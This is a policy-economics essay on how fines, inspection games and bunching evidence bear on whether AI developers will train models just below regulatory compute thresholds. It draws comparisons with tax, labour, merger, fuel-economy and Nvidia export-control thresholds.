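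Compute thresholds could be enforced in either way. When outside researchers estimate the size of models, they find large excesses much more easily than small ones. A flat fine is then less of a problem, because the chance of detection rises with the excess even though the fine does not. But if the Commission asked every developer for its parameter and token counts, it would be about as likely to find an excess of 8% as one of 800%. By Shavell's argument, better detection near the threshold would strengthen the case for a graded fine.

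There is also an argument for treating small violations leniently. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find that for minor acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. Training a harmless model that is 1% over the 10^25 threshold might be one of those acts. But legalising small excesses would require raising the threshold, and developers could then cluster below the new one.

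A developer that crosses the threshold and complies has even less reason to keep its model small. On The Future Society's figures, going from 10^25 to 10^26 adds only about €0.4 million to the cost of complying. A developer that has decided to pay that cost at 1.1 × 10^25 might as well train the larger model, if it can afford the computing. Whether that is a problem depends on how well the duties work, because a large model that its developer has tested may be safer than a small untested one.

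### When the developer can't be sure where the line is

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which side of the threshold it is on. In practice, its count may differ from the regulator's by several percent, and then it has to choose how close to the threshold to go.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission that preceded their better-known article of 1986, analyse this choice. A company chooses a level of some activity, x, without knowing exactly where a court will put the limit. F(x) is the chance that the court puts it below x and holds the company liable. If every violator pays the same fine, K, the company expects:

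profit = B(x) − K × F(x)

B(x) is the benefit of the activity. The company increases x until a little more would raise the expected fine by as much as it raises the benefit.

The company might escape punishment even at a high x, which encourages it to do more than the law allows. But reducing x also reduces the chance of paying anything, which encourages it to do less than the law allows. The second incentive is stronger when the fine for a slight violation is large. Calfee and Craswell show that companies may overcomply even if courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Risk aversion makes overcompliance more likely.

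Suppose the example developer has decided to stay below the threshold. The Commission's count will differ from its own by a random error with a standard deviation of 5% of the threshold. If the developer plans for 0.999 × 10^25, there is a 49% chance that the Commission's count will exceed 10^25. If it plans for 0.95 × 10^25, the chance falls to 16%, but the larger cut costs it about another €52,000 in lost performance. If the Commission checked every model and always imposed the maximum fine on those over the threshold, this reduction of 33 percentage points would save the developer €5 million on average. The Commission doesn't do that, so the larger cut pays only if it would check and punish at least about 1% of the time.

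An honest developer in Europe probably faces less than that, because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so it can plan right up to the threshold without much risk. If the Commission withdrew that tolerance, it would mostly change the behaviour of developers that were already trying to obey. The cautious ones might leave a gap of 5% or 10% below the threshold, while developers that expected never to be checked would carry on as before.

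*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), however, argues that greater uncertainty about the law or the facts harms companies in legal systems where larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. Compute thresholds work this way, so a developer would value a clear counting rule. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that less uncertainty tends to lead companies to take more compliant positions, and that legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time.

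That last point applies to distillation under the state laws. While nobody knows whether the larger model's compute counts toward the threshold, a developer can ask several law firms and act on the most convenient opinion. A regulator could stop this by settling the question, but developers would then also know exactly how much they can do without crossing the threshold.

### Costs that are not fines

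Becker's model can include punishments other than fines if we convert them into money. For a prison sentence, Becker adds the prisoner's lost earnings to the value of the lost freedom. If we convert the punishments for AI developers in the same way, S may be much larger than the fine.

The Commission can withdraw a model from the European market. A developer that earns €40 million a year in profit from its European customers would lose that much if the model were off the market for a year. A 2% chance of this costs it €800,000 on average, more than a 4.5% chance of the maximum fine. Proportionality makes the Commission unlikely to withdraw a harmless model for a first offence of being 8% over the threshold, and the developer could avoid withdrawal by complying as soon as the Commission got in touch. Withdrawal is a more realistic threat to a company that refuses to cooperate.

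Paying a fine doesn't cancel the duties either, so a developer that is caught usually has to pay S and then C. It should therefore compare C with p × (S + C). This lowers the chance of being caught at which complying becomes cheaper from 33% to 25% for a €15 million fine, and from 17% to 14% for a €30 million one. Even California's $1 million fine would be enough in theory if the chance of being caught were above 83%. In the table above, the developer at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would now expect to pay €4 million for breaking the rule, and would prefer to stay below the threshold. Delay makes breaking the rule more attractive, because if an investigation takes two years, the developer may have retired the model by the time it ends and avoided most of the duties.

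The cost of a damaged reputation is harder to estimate. A bank or a hospital may refuse to buy a model from a company that hid it from the regulator, and losing one large contract could cost more than complying with the duties. Investors preparing to sell shares will ask about undisclosed violations. These costs are greatest for companies with cautious customers, and close to zero for a company that gives its model away and has no contracts to lose. A developer may also gain from complying, because customers often want the same test results as the regulator. Some developers might welcome the systemic-risk label as proof that their model is among the most capable. Staying below the threshold would then cost them more than the loss formula would show.

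In the model, the company is also a single person who adds up the costs. In a real company, the manager who decides whether to notify may have a bonus that depends on the release date, and may have left by the time a fine arrives. He would then get most of the benefit of keeping quiet and bear almost none of the cost. An engineer on the same project gains nothing from the concealment and could damage her career by going along with it. Many companies would file the notification without making the calculation, because their lawyers tell them to. A fine on the company affects the manager only if someone inside holds him responsible. New York's proposal to have a senior officer certify the filings would give that officer a reason to ask for the compute count before signing.

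## Adding rivals and the regulator to the calculation

The single-developer comparison used a fixed 4.5% chance of a fine for a developer that deliberately goes slightly over the threshold. But the Commission chooses how many developers to investigate, and it will probably investigate fewer if it expects them to obey. The comparison also left out how competitors' actions affect the value of the larger model. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can deal with both problems.

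### The inspection game

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €1 billion has already trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. It can spend €5 million to meet its duties, or ignore them and risk the maximum fine of €30 million.

The regulator has costs too. Assume an investigation costs it €1 million and always uncovers any breach. If the developer breaks the rule and the regulator doesn't investigate, an untested model stays on the market, which the regulator counts as a loss of €10 million. It avoids that loss if it finds the breach. The table shows what each side gains or loses, in millions of euros, compared with the case where the developer complies and the regulator doesn't investigate.

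| | Regulator investigates | Regulator doesn't investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −1 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Developer breaks the rule | Developer −25, regulator −1 | Developer +5, regulator −10 |

None of the four combinations is stable. If the regulator is sure to investigate, the developer complies. The regulator is then wasting its money, so it stops investigating. The developer then breaks the rule, and the regulator starts investigating again. In the only stable outcome, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

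If the regulator investigates with probability q, breaking the rule is worth 5 − 30q to the developer. Complying is worth zero, so the developer is indifferent between the two when q is one in six. If the developer breaks the rule with probability v, not investigating costs the regulator 10v on average. An investigation costs €1 million, so the regulator's two options cost the same when v is 10%.

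If the maximum fine doubles to €60 million, the regulator needs to investigate only one time in twelve to keep the developer indifferent. The developer still breaks the rule 10% of the time, because v depends only on the regulator's costs, which don't include the fine. The regulator is no better off, because it saves about €83,000 per developer on investigations but loses the same amount from breaches it no longer catches.

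Tsebelis (1989) proves this for police and speeding drivers in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. He argues that Becker and Stigler treated the police as a risk that stays the same whatever people do. He also applies the result to regulated industries and shows that rewarding lawful behaviour fails in the same way. In the example, halving the cost of the duties would halve the number of investigations and leave the violation rate at 10%.

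Violations fall only if the regulator's costs and benefits change. If an investigation cost €0.5 million, the developer would break the rule 5% of the time. Asking for a parameter count and a token count should cost much less than a full investigation, so it could reduce violations substantially. If the regulator kept the fines, it would also have more reason to investigate, and a larger fine would then reduce violations.

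As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little data to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since poor data could hide a real effect. He also accepts that a higher penalty reduces violations in the short run, until the police notice the drop and enforce less. In AI regulation the short run may last years, because the Commission may need that long to learn how often developers break the rules.

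### How a small excess changes the game

Tsebelis assumes that the police would rather enforce the law than ignore a violation. A regulator may not have that preference when a model is only 5% over the threshold. If it values the harm from leaving that model untested at €2 million instead of €10 million, the developer breaks the rule half the time. If it values the harm at less than €1 million, the regulator never investigates, so the developer always breaks the rule, whatever the size of the fine.

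A developer that hasn't started training has a cheaper alternative. If its planned model is 8% over the threshold, it can stay below for about €31,000. The inspection game suggests that this cheaper alternative shouldn't reduce violations either. The regulator would investigate only about one developer in a thousand, which is enough for the risk of a €30 million fine to outweigh a gain of €31,000.

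However, a breach can come to light without the regulator choosing to investigate, because an engineer may report it. The earlier guesses were that the Commission proves 60% of the planned breaches it notices and fines half of those. On those figures, a tip-off chance of about one in 300 would be enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable, provided the Commission follows up its tips. The developer would then stay below the threshold every time, and Tsebelis's cycle would never start.

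His result is therefore more worrying for developers that can't easily stay below the threshold. Examples are a developer that learns only after training that it has crossed the threshold, and one that wants a model at twice the threshold.

### A regulator that announces its inspections

The regulator in the example can relax whenever it sees developers obeying. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes the alternative, inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a proof for games like the one above and traces the idea to Michael Maschler's 1966 work.

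Suppose the regulator announces that it will investigate 17% of developers, chosen by lottery. Breaking the rule now loses a developer €0.1 million on average (5 − 30 × 0.17), so developers comply. The investigation rate has hardly changed from one in six, but violations have dropped from 10% to zero. The regulator's average cost per developer has also fallen, from €1 million to €0.17 million.

The size of the fine also matters again. With a maximum of €60 million, the regulator could announce a rate of 8.5% and get the same compliance at half the cost.

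Tsebelis claims that his result also holds when the police move first. If they enforced the law more often than the equilibrium rate, he argues, the public would stop violating it and the police would want to cut back. That is true of police who can change their minds, but von Stengel's inspector cannot change its mind once it has moved, so which result applies depends on whether a regulator can bind itself. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification, observes that inspected parties act legally in the vast majority of cases. This is consistent with a committed inspector, but also with Tsebelis's game if the equilibrium violation rate is low.

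The promise is difficult to keep because a regulator that succeeds in deterring violations will find none when it investigates. After 20 investigations of compliant developers, a finance ministry may well ask why it should pay for more. Ahmadzadeh (2026) names political pressure as one reason commitments fail in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*. Another is that courts struggle to tell whether a regulator has broken a promise to act with a certain probability. A reputation built through dealings with many firms can help.

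Ahmadzadeh models a regulator that sets pollution standards and pays for inspections. If the regulator can commit to only one of the two, its best policy is to inspect by a fixed rule instead of a lottery. The model has no fines, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. But the Commission might find it easier to promise a compute check on every model from a company above a certain size than a 17% lottery, because anyone could see whether it had kept its promise.

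A regulator needs enough staff to carry out either a fixed rule or a lottery. In *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, Solan and Zhao (2017) study a committed inspector who can visit only one of two firms at a time. In the simplest version of this problem, a regulator that can investigate one of six developers a year gives each a one-in-six chance of investigation, which is just enough to deter them with a €30 million fine. With 30 developers, the chance falls to one in 30, and the fine would have to exceed €150 million. A higher maximum fine therefore helps a committed regulator with too few investigators.

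Von Stengel also works out when to use a limited number of inspections. With one inspection to use in four quarters, and the gains and fines above, the inspector should choose each of the first three quarters with a one-in-nine chance and the last with a two-in-three chance. If the inspector uses the inspection early, nothing deters the firm for the rest of the year, and it breaks the rule as soon as no inspections remain. This is less of a problem for training compute, because the Commission can ask for the logs of a training run that ended last year, while von Stengel's inspector can catch a violation only as it happens.

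Measurement error raises the inspection rate that a committed regulator needs. If the regulator's count has a random error with a standard deviation of 5% of the threshold, a check will miss 16% of models at 1.05 × 10^25 and 42% of those at 1.01 × 10^25. The required rate rises from 17% to 20% for the first group and 29% for the second. The same error would wrongly put 42% of models at 0.99 × 10^25 over the threshold. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) consider inspections that can raise such false alarms and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an announced procedure still leads the inspected party to obey.

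### Two developers near the threshold

A competitor changes how much a developer loses by staying below the threshold. Suppose two companies sell similar models and would each earn €20 million if both stayed below it. If both cross it and comply, neither gains an advantage, and each earns €15 million after paying €5 million to meet the regulatory duties.

If only one developer crosses the threshold, it wins some customers with its better model. Crossing alone is worthwhile if those customers bring in more than €5 million, and following a rival across is worthwhile if staying behind would cost more than that. The gain from crossing alone and the loss from staying behind can differ, because some customers may leave for a third company or start buying a model for the first time.

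| Gain from crossing alone | Loss from staying below alone | What the developers do | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | €3 million | Both stay below | €20 million each |
| €3 million | €8 million | Both stay below or both cross | €20 million or €15 million each |
| €8 million | €8 million | Both cross | €15 million each |
| €8 million | €3 million | One crosses | €23 million and €17 million |

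In the second row, the threshold can help the two developers coordinate on holding back. Each is happy to stay below it if it trusts the other to do the same, and a number written in law gives them a shared limit. That trust may be hard to build, since neither can see the other's compute count before release, and perhaps not afterwards.

In the third row, each developer crosses the threshold whatever the other does, although both would earn more if they could agree not to cross. The threshold still makes both of them evaluate their models, which may be all that lawmakers wanted.

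These results assume that any developer that crosses the threshold also complies. With a 4.5% chance of a €15 million fine, a developer that ignores the duties expects to pay only about €0.7 million. In the first row, it could cross without complying and earn about €22.3 million, while its law-abiding rival's profit fell to €17 million. The rival would then do better to do the same and earn about €19.3 million. Weak enforcement thus leads both developers to cross when they would otherwise have held back, and it rewards the one that breaks the rules first. To prevent this, the expected fine would have to exceed the €3 million gain, which requires more than a 20% chance of the maximum fine.

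For a model 8% over the threshold, the gain from being the only developer to cross is probably close to zero, since customers wouldn't notice the difference in quality. A narrow lead in a published ranking might attract some of them, but chance variation in the tests could easily reverse it. Rivalry should matter more for a developer planning a model at about twice the threshold, which was already the most tempted to hide its crossing.

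Competition can also make the duties more expensive. The Future Society's estimate included four months of evaluation. If releasing a model four months late cost a developer €10 million in lost sales, complying would cost €15 million in total, and a €15 million fine would only match that cost even if it were certain to be imposed. The real delay should be shorter, because a developer can prepare the tests and write much of the documentation while the model is still training.

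### Evolutionary models of AI races

The players in the examples so far calculate their best move. Evolutionary game theory instead models a population of players who copy whatever has worked well for others. Computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have used it to study races between AI developers.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), two developers choose in each round whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c. Unsafe work is s times as fast, and the developers divide the market's benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. The row developer earns:

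| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 10, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a safe developer earns 4 against a safe rival and 3 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 6 against a safe rival and 5 against an unsafe one. Unsafe work therefore earns 2 more whatever the rival does, half of it from speed and half from the saved safety cost. The rival's choice matters only over several rounds, when developers can respond to each other's past behaviour. The full model also includes a prize for winning the race and a risk that unsafe work ends in disaster.

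An earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (2019), adds a simple form of regulation in which an unsafe developer has some chance of being caught and earning nothing in that round. With the numbers above, this chance must exceed one in three to make unsafe work unprofitable against a safe rival. If unsafe work were no faster, it would earn 5 instead of 6, and a chance above one in five would be enough. A developer who only just crosses the threshold is close to this second case, because a few percent more compute gives almost no lead and the developer mostly saves the cost of the duties.

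In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), Han and his co-authors then studied how punishments and rewards affect such races. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises this line of work. Punishing all unsafe work helps in races where developers cut corners although society would be better off if they worked safely, but it suppresses innovation in races where fast innovation is worth its risks. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment reduces corner-cutting in the first kind of race without slowing down the second.

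Automatically punishing the developer of a harmless AI model just over the threshold might do more harm than good. The theoretical models can't confirm this, because they class developers only as safe or unsafe and don't distinguish between being 5% and 500% over a threshold. The advice drawn from them on commitments is also hard to apply. California penalises a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, but the law requires it to have one. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, so a developer that fears punishment for breaking it can decline to sign. The approach would work only if signing brought a benefit that outweighed the risk.

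### Safety floors and openness thresholds

A developer's response to a rule also depends on the companies that build on its model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The generalist invests in performance and safety first, then the specialist does the same, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both.

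Laufer and colleagues find that a weak minimum aimed mainly at the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be without regulation. Suppose that without regulation the generalist would bring safety to 4 and the specialist would raise it to 6. If the law requires the finished product to reach 5, the generalist can stop at 2, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference, and the product ends up at 5 instead of 6. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, some weak rule backfires in this way whenever both companies would have invested something in safety and performance without regulation.

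Regulating only the generalist never backfires in the model. Suitable minimum safety standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will take advantage of it.

This gives a reason to worry about developers that stop just below 10^25 FLOP. They escape the systemic-risk duties, while a specialist company that builds a medical product on their model may still have duties under the AI Act. More of the regulation then falls on the specialist, which is the arrangement that can backfire. But this is an inference from a theoretical model that has no compute threshold. Companies in that model also cannot breach the minimums, so it can't show whether a given fine would deter anyone.

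None of these models includes a threshold in training compute, and Heim and Koessler argue for one without a formal model. The closest equivalent is *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025). In it, a generalist chooses how open to make its AI model, from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open), and a specialist then decides how much to improve it. The regulator sets a threshold on this scale, and a generalist that falls short of it pays a fixed penalty, however small the shortfall.

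This creates a notch like the one at a compute threshold, except that costs are lower above the threshold instead of below it. Qiu and colleagues show that the generalist's best choice is always one of a few values, including the threshold itself. A generalist that would like to be slightly less open than the law requires can avoid the whole penalty by opening its model a little more. The same reasoning supports the earlier prediction of a cluster just below the compute threshold of 10^25. Qiu and colleagues also find that the model's initial performance determines whether raising the penalty or moving the threshold has more effect on the generalist's choice, so a change that influences one developer may not influence another.

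The penalty in their model is automatic, and everyone knows exactly how open each AI model is. A real developer at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can miscount its compute or not report it, but their model allows neither. It also has no competing generalist that might cross the threshold first.

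## Testing for avoidance with evidence from other regulated thresholds

The calculations so far predict that developers will train models just below 10^25 FLOP but few just above it. They depend on guessed probabilities and an assumed cost of €5 million for complying with the duties. Tax, labour and competition law have used numerical thresholds for much longer, and economists have found in official records that people often cluster just below them. It is harder to tell whether those people changed their behaviour or only the number they reported.

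### How economists measure bunching

In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed a method for studying notches using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which rose at each bracket, creating a notch. If the rate rose by one percentage point at 500,000 rupees, earning one more rupee at that threshold would add about 5,000 rupees to the tax bill.

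The method compares the number of people at each income with the number expected if there were no notch. Nobody can observe the second number, so Kleven and Waseem estimate it. They sort taxpayers into 100-rupee income bands, set aside the bands near the notch, where people may have adjusted their income, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve then gives the expected number in the bands they set aside.

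Suppose a law puts extra duties on companies above size 100, and the curve gives the expected numbers in this invented example:

| Company size | 90–95 | 95–100 | 100–105 | 105–110 | 110–115 | 115–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Observed | 110 | 160 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Difference | 0 | +60 | −35 | −20 | −5 | 0 |

There are 60 more companies than expected just below the threshold and 60 fewer above it, so 60 companies most likely shrank or stopped growing. An excess below the threshold without a matching gap above it could have another cause, such as companies reporting round numbers.

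The gap also shows how many companies failed to react. If the duties cost so much that every company between 100 and 105 would be better off at 100, that range should be empty. It still contains 55 of the expected 90 companies, so about 61% didn't respond, perhaps because they didn't know the rule or couldn't adjust in time. If the same share failed to respond further up, the excess without these obstacles would have been about 154 companies instead of 60.

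In Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners who could have gained by earning slightly less didn't do so, and neither did 50% to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem calculate that if nothing had kept wage earners from adjusting their incomes, the bunching just below the tax thresholds would have been ten times larger. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to miss out on the gain. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule without jumps, and both the bunching below the thresholds and the gap above them disappeared, which is good evidence that the jumps had caused them.

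An AI developer that intends to obey the law and is 8% over the European threshold is in a similar position, because it would pay an assumed €5 million for an improvement worth about €31,000. It should make this mistake less often than a Pakistani wage earner, since it has lawyers and plans its training runs in advance.

The method needs a lot of data. If the expected count is 100, chance typically moves the observed count by about ten in either direction, so an excess of 60 is clearly too large to be chance. If the expected count is four, chance typically moves the observed count by about two, so a 60% excess, which is only two or three extra models, could easily be chance.

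Kleven and Waseem separate real changes in earnings from misreporting by comparing employees' taxable income with the wages that employers in Pakistan report to the tax authority. Employees cannot easily falsify the employers' reports. If the employers' figures bunch as much as the employees' taxable income, people have really changed what they earn. By this test, about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real.

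### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Until a series of reforms that began in 2015, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. It had to give the works council a budget of 0.2% of payroll and the council's members 20 paid hours a month for council work. The main requirements generally applied only once a firm had had at least 50 employees for at least 12 months over the previous three years, and the firm then had another 12 months to comply.

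*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) examines French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls in a regular way as size increases, but the paper finds a bulge in France just below 50 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and fewer firms than expected at every larger size. The United States has no such bulge.

Garicano and colleagues explain this with a model in which more capable managers run larger firms. A manager who would otherwise employ 52 people stops at 49 to avoid the duties. A much more capable manager accepts the duties but hires fewer people than they would without them, because each one now costs more. From the drop in the number of larger firms, they infer that the duties cost those firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages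 could fall freely, and find that workers bear most of it.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, doubt that so many firms really stopped growing. The usual figures for firm size come from tax returns, where employers state how many people they employ. Employers also report each employee separately to the social security system, which uses the records to calculate pensions and other benefits. When Askenazy and colleagues counted employees from those records, they found no clear peak at 49 or drop at 50.

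They conclude that many employers gave a false number on their tax returns. Employers could do this because the headcount that mattered in labour law was complicated, with different rules for part-time, temporary and apprentice staff, and employees couldn't see the contracts they would need to check it. In practice nobody punished a false declaration. Labour duties were supposed to depend on a different count from the one on the tax return. Yet whether a firm had a works council or a profit-sharing scheme followed the number it had declared, not the more accurate one.

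The social security records don't reproduce the legal headcount exactly, so errors might have blurred a real peak at 49. But small errors couldn't easily hide a drop that continues at all larger sizes. Garicano and colleagues say their results hold up when they consider ways of evading the rules, but their cost estimate relies on that drop, which the social security records don't show. Askenazy and colleagues therefore have the stronger case that the threshold restrained growth less than the tax returns suggest.

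The same doubt would apply to a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP if developers had supplied the figures themselves. They might have trained smaller models or chosen a way of counting that kept the total under the threshold. The nearest equivalent to the social security records would be bills and usage logs from the cloud companies that rent out the chips, but developers with their own data centres have no such outside record.

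France is probably a poor guide to how often AI developers would lie. Many thousands of French firms had close to 50 employees, far too many for the authorities to check, and a firm that lied risked almost nothing. But few companies train models near 10^25, and giving the European Commission misleading information is itself a ground for a fine.

### Mergers too small to report

US merger law resembles the AI laws more closely, because its threshold also mainly determines what companies must tell the authorities. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the federal competition authorities and wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. A smaller merger that harms competition is just as illegal, but the authorities have to find out about it some other way.

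In 2001 Congress raised the merger notification threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) uses this change to measure how much notification had deterred harmful mergers. He compares mergers that no longer needed notification with larger ones that still did. Within each group, he also compares mergers between direct competitors, which the authorities are most likely to oppose, with other mergers. If notification had been deterring harmful mergers, mergers between competitors should have increased only among the newly exempt deals.

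Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that notifications fell by 70% and investigations by 90%. The online appendix to his 2019 paper estimates that there were 324 more mergers between competitors a year. The authorities had been preventing many mergers without investigating them, because companies that expected to be blocked didn't propose them.

For AI, this suggests that a duty to notify can influence a developer even if the fine for failing to notify is small. A developer that must tell the Commission about its model knows that officials may examine the model. A developer that stays below the threshold lacks that reason for caution, although courts can still hold it liable for any harm. The comparison with mergers is limited because a regulator can stop a merger before it does damage, while the Commission often hears about a model only when training is under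 way or finished.

Wollmann didn't use bunching to study the $50 million threshold, because people like round prices. His data include 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only five to ten in each of the neighbouring $100,000 intervals. He also thought companies were unlikely to manipulate the price, because the act forbids doing so to avoid notification and he presumed the penalties would be very large.

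Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification threshold. The threshold has risen with the size of the economy since 2005, reaching $101 million in 2022, so it rarely coincides with a round number. They describe several checks in an earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). The cluster moves with the threshold every year, and there is no cluster at the following year's threshold or among hotel and real estate deals, which never need notification.

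The contracts suggest how companies keep deals below the threshold. Deals just below it more often include an earnout, an extra payment if the acquired business does well. Nobody knows in advance what the earnout will be worth, so the buyer has some freedom in valuing the deal. Sellers accept a lower price, but they are more likely to receive cash and their chief executives are more likely to keep a job. The buyer gets much the same company, and the value that counts towards the threshold is lower.

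AI developers may have a similar reason to distil a larger model, because the Commission doesn't count that model's training. In both cases, a company can follow the rule and keep most of what it wanted by shifting value to something the rule measures badly or not at all.

Companies can also make small deals harder to find. Of more than 123,000 mergers in Wollmann's later study, 59.7% had no published price. After 2001, mergers without a price increased by nearly 50% relative to those with one. He argues that companies withhold the terms of exempt deals partly to avoid attracting the authorities' attention. Earlier estimates left these deals out, so they missed more than half of the business affected. Researchers looking for AI models near a compute threshold could make the same mistake, because developers with something to hide may not publish their compute.

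Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that requiring notification of every US dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis patients need treatment close to home, so even a small merger can leave them without an alternative. Notifying regulators of a merger is also much cheaper than evaluating and securing an AI model, so a lower compute threshold is unlikely to bring as high a return.

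### Fuel economy and bank assets

Car makers can aim at a threshold precisely. The US Gas Guzzler Tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4, and it rises in steps for less efficient cars. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that car makers manipulated their ratings so that models just qualified for better treatment, both under the tax and on the fuel-economy labels that every new car must carry.

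A manufacturer that needs to improve a car's fuel economy by only a tenth of a mile per gallon can look for a minor design change. The change may save drivers a little fuel, but the tax saving is disproportionately large. AI developers have similar control over training compute because they can choose the number of tokens. However, a manufacturer can send a car back to the laboratory for another test, which a developer can't do with a training run.

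The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. New York Community Bancorp kept its average assets just below that level for several years. After Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion, the bank finished 2018 with about $52 billion. The timing fits avoidance, but one example can't show how common avoidance was.

Dodd-Frank also shows why the date of measurement matters. The Federal Reserve averaged a bank's assets over four quarters for the $50 billion threshold, but it used year-end assets for the cap on debit-card fees, which starts at $10 billion. A bank slightly over $10 billion could avoid the cap by selling loans in December and buying others in January. AI developers can't do this with training compute, because the total never goes down. SB 53's revenue test is more vulnerable, because a company could postpone some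 sales from December to January. A growing company would delay coverage by only a year, however.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The closest case to AI training is the US export limits on the chips that developers train on. In October 2022, the US Department of Commerce began to require a licence for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, and it usually refused applications. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has since designed several products to fall below the limits.

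The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, or 4% over the limit. Its links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

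Nvidia needed to get below only one of the limits. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 had a processing score of about 15,800, so getting below 4,800 would have meant cutting its speed by more than two-thirds. Nvidia slowed the chip's links instead and sold this version as the H800.

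Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can partly work around them. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. The chips had complied with the rule but still gave China much of the computing power that the rule was meant to deny it.

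In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links and added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't get around the limits by using many small, powerful chips. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify the department before shipping chips in a lower tier, which started at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

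Nvidia then prepared another set of chips for China. The values below follow from their published specifications.

| Chip | Measure | Value | Limit it stayed under | Distance below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Processing score | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.14 | 3.2 | 1.8% |
| L2 | Processing score | 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D | Processing score | 4,707 | 4,800 | 1.9% |

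The RTX 4090 D is a gaming card, and only the limit of 4,800 applied to it. The ordinary RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, which is 10% over the limit, so Nvidia made a version that was 11% slower. Four products are too few for the bunching method, but Nvidia made them specifically for China, and all four are very unlikely to have ended up within 4% of a limit by chance.

The change was real, since the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing speed. But the 2023 rule didn't limit how fast a chip could read its own memory, and the H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. It also kept the H100's fast links between chips. Training depends mostly on processing speed, while producing answers often depends more on memory speed, so the H20 was poor for training large models but good for running them.

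A developer near a compute threshold could do much the same by keeping training compute below the threshold and using more computation for each answer the finished model gives.

The government was slow to react. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could use it for AI, she would restrict its export the next day. But the H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when the Commerce Department, under a new administration, told Nvidia that the chip would need an export licence because of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

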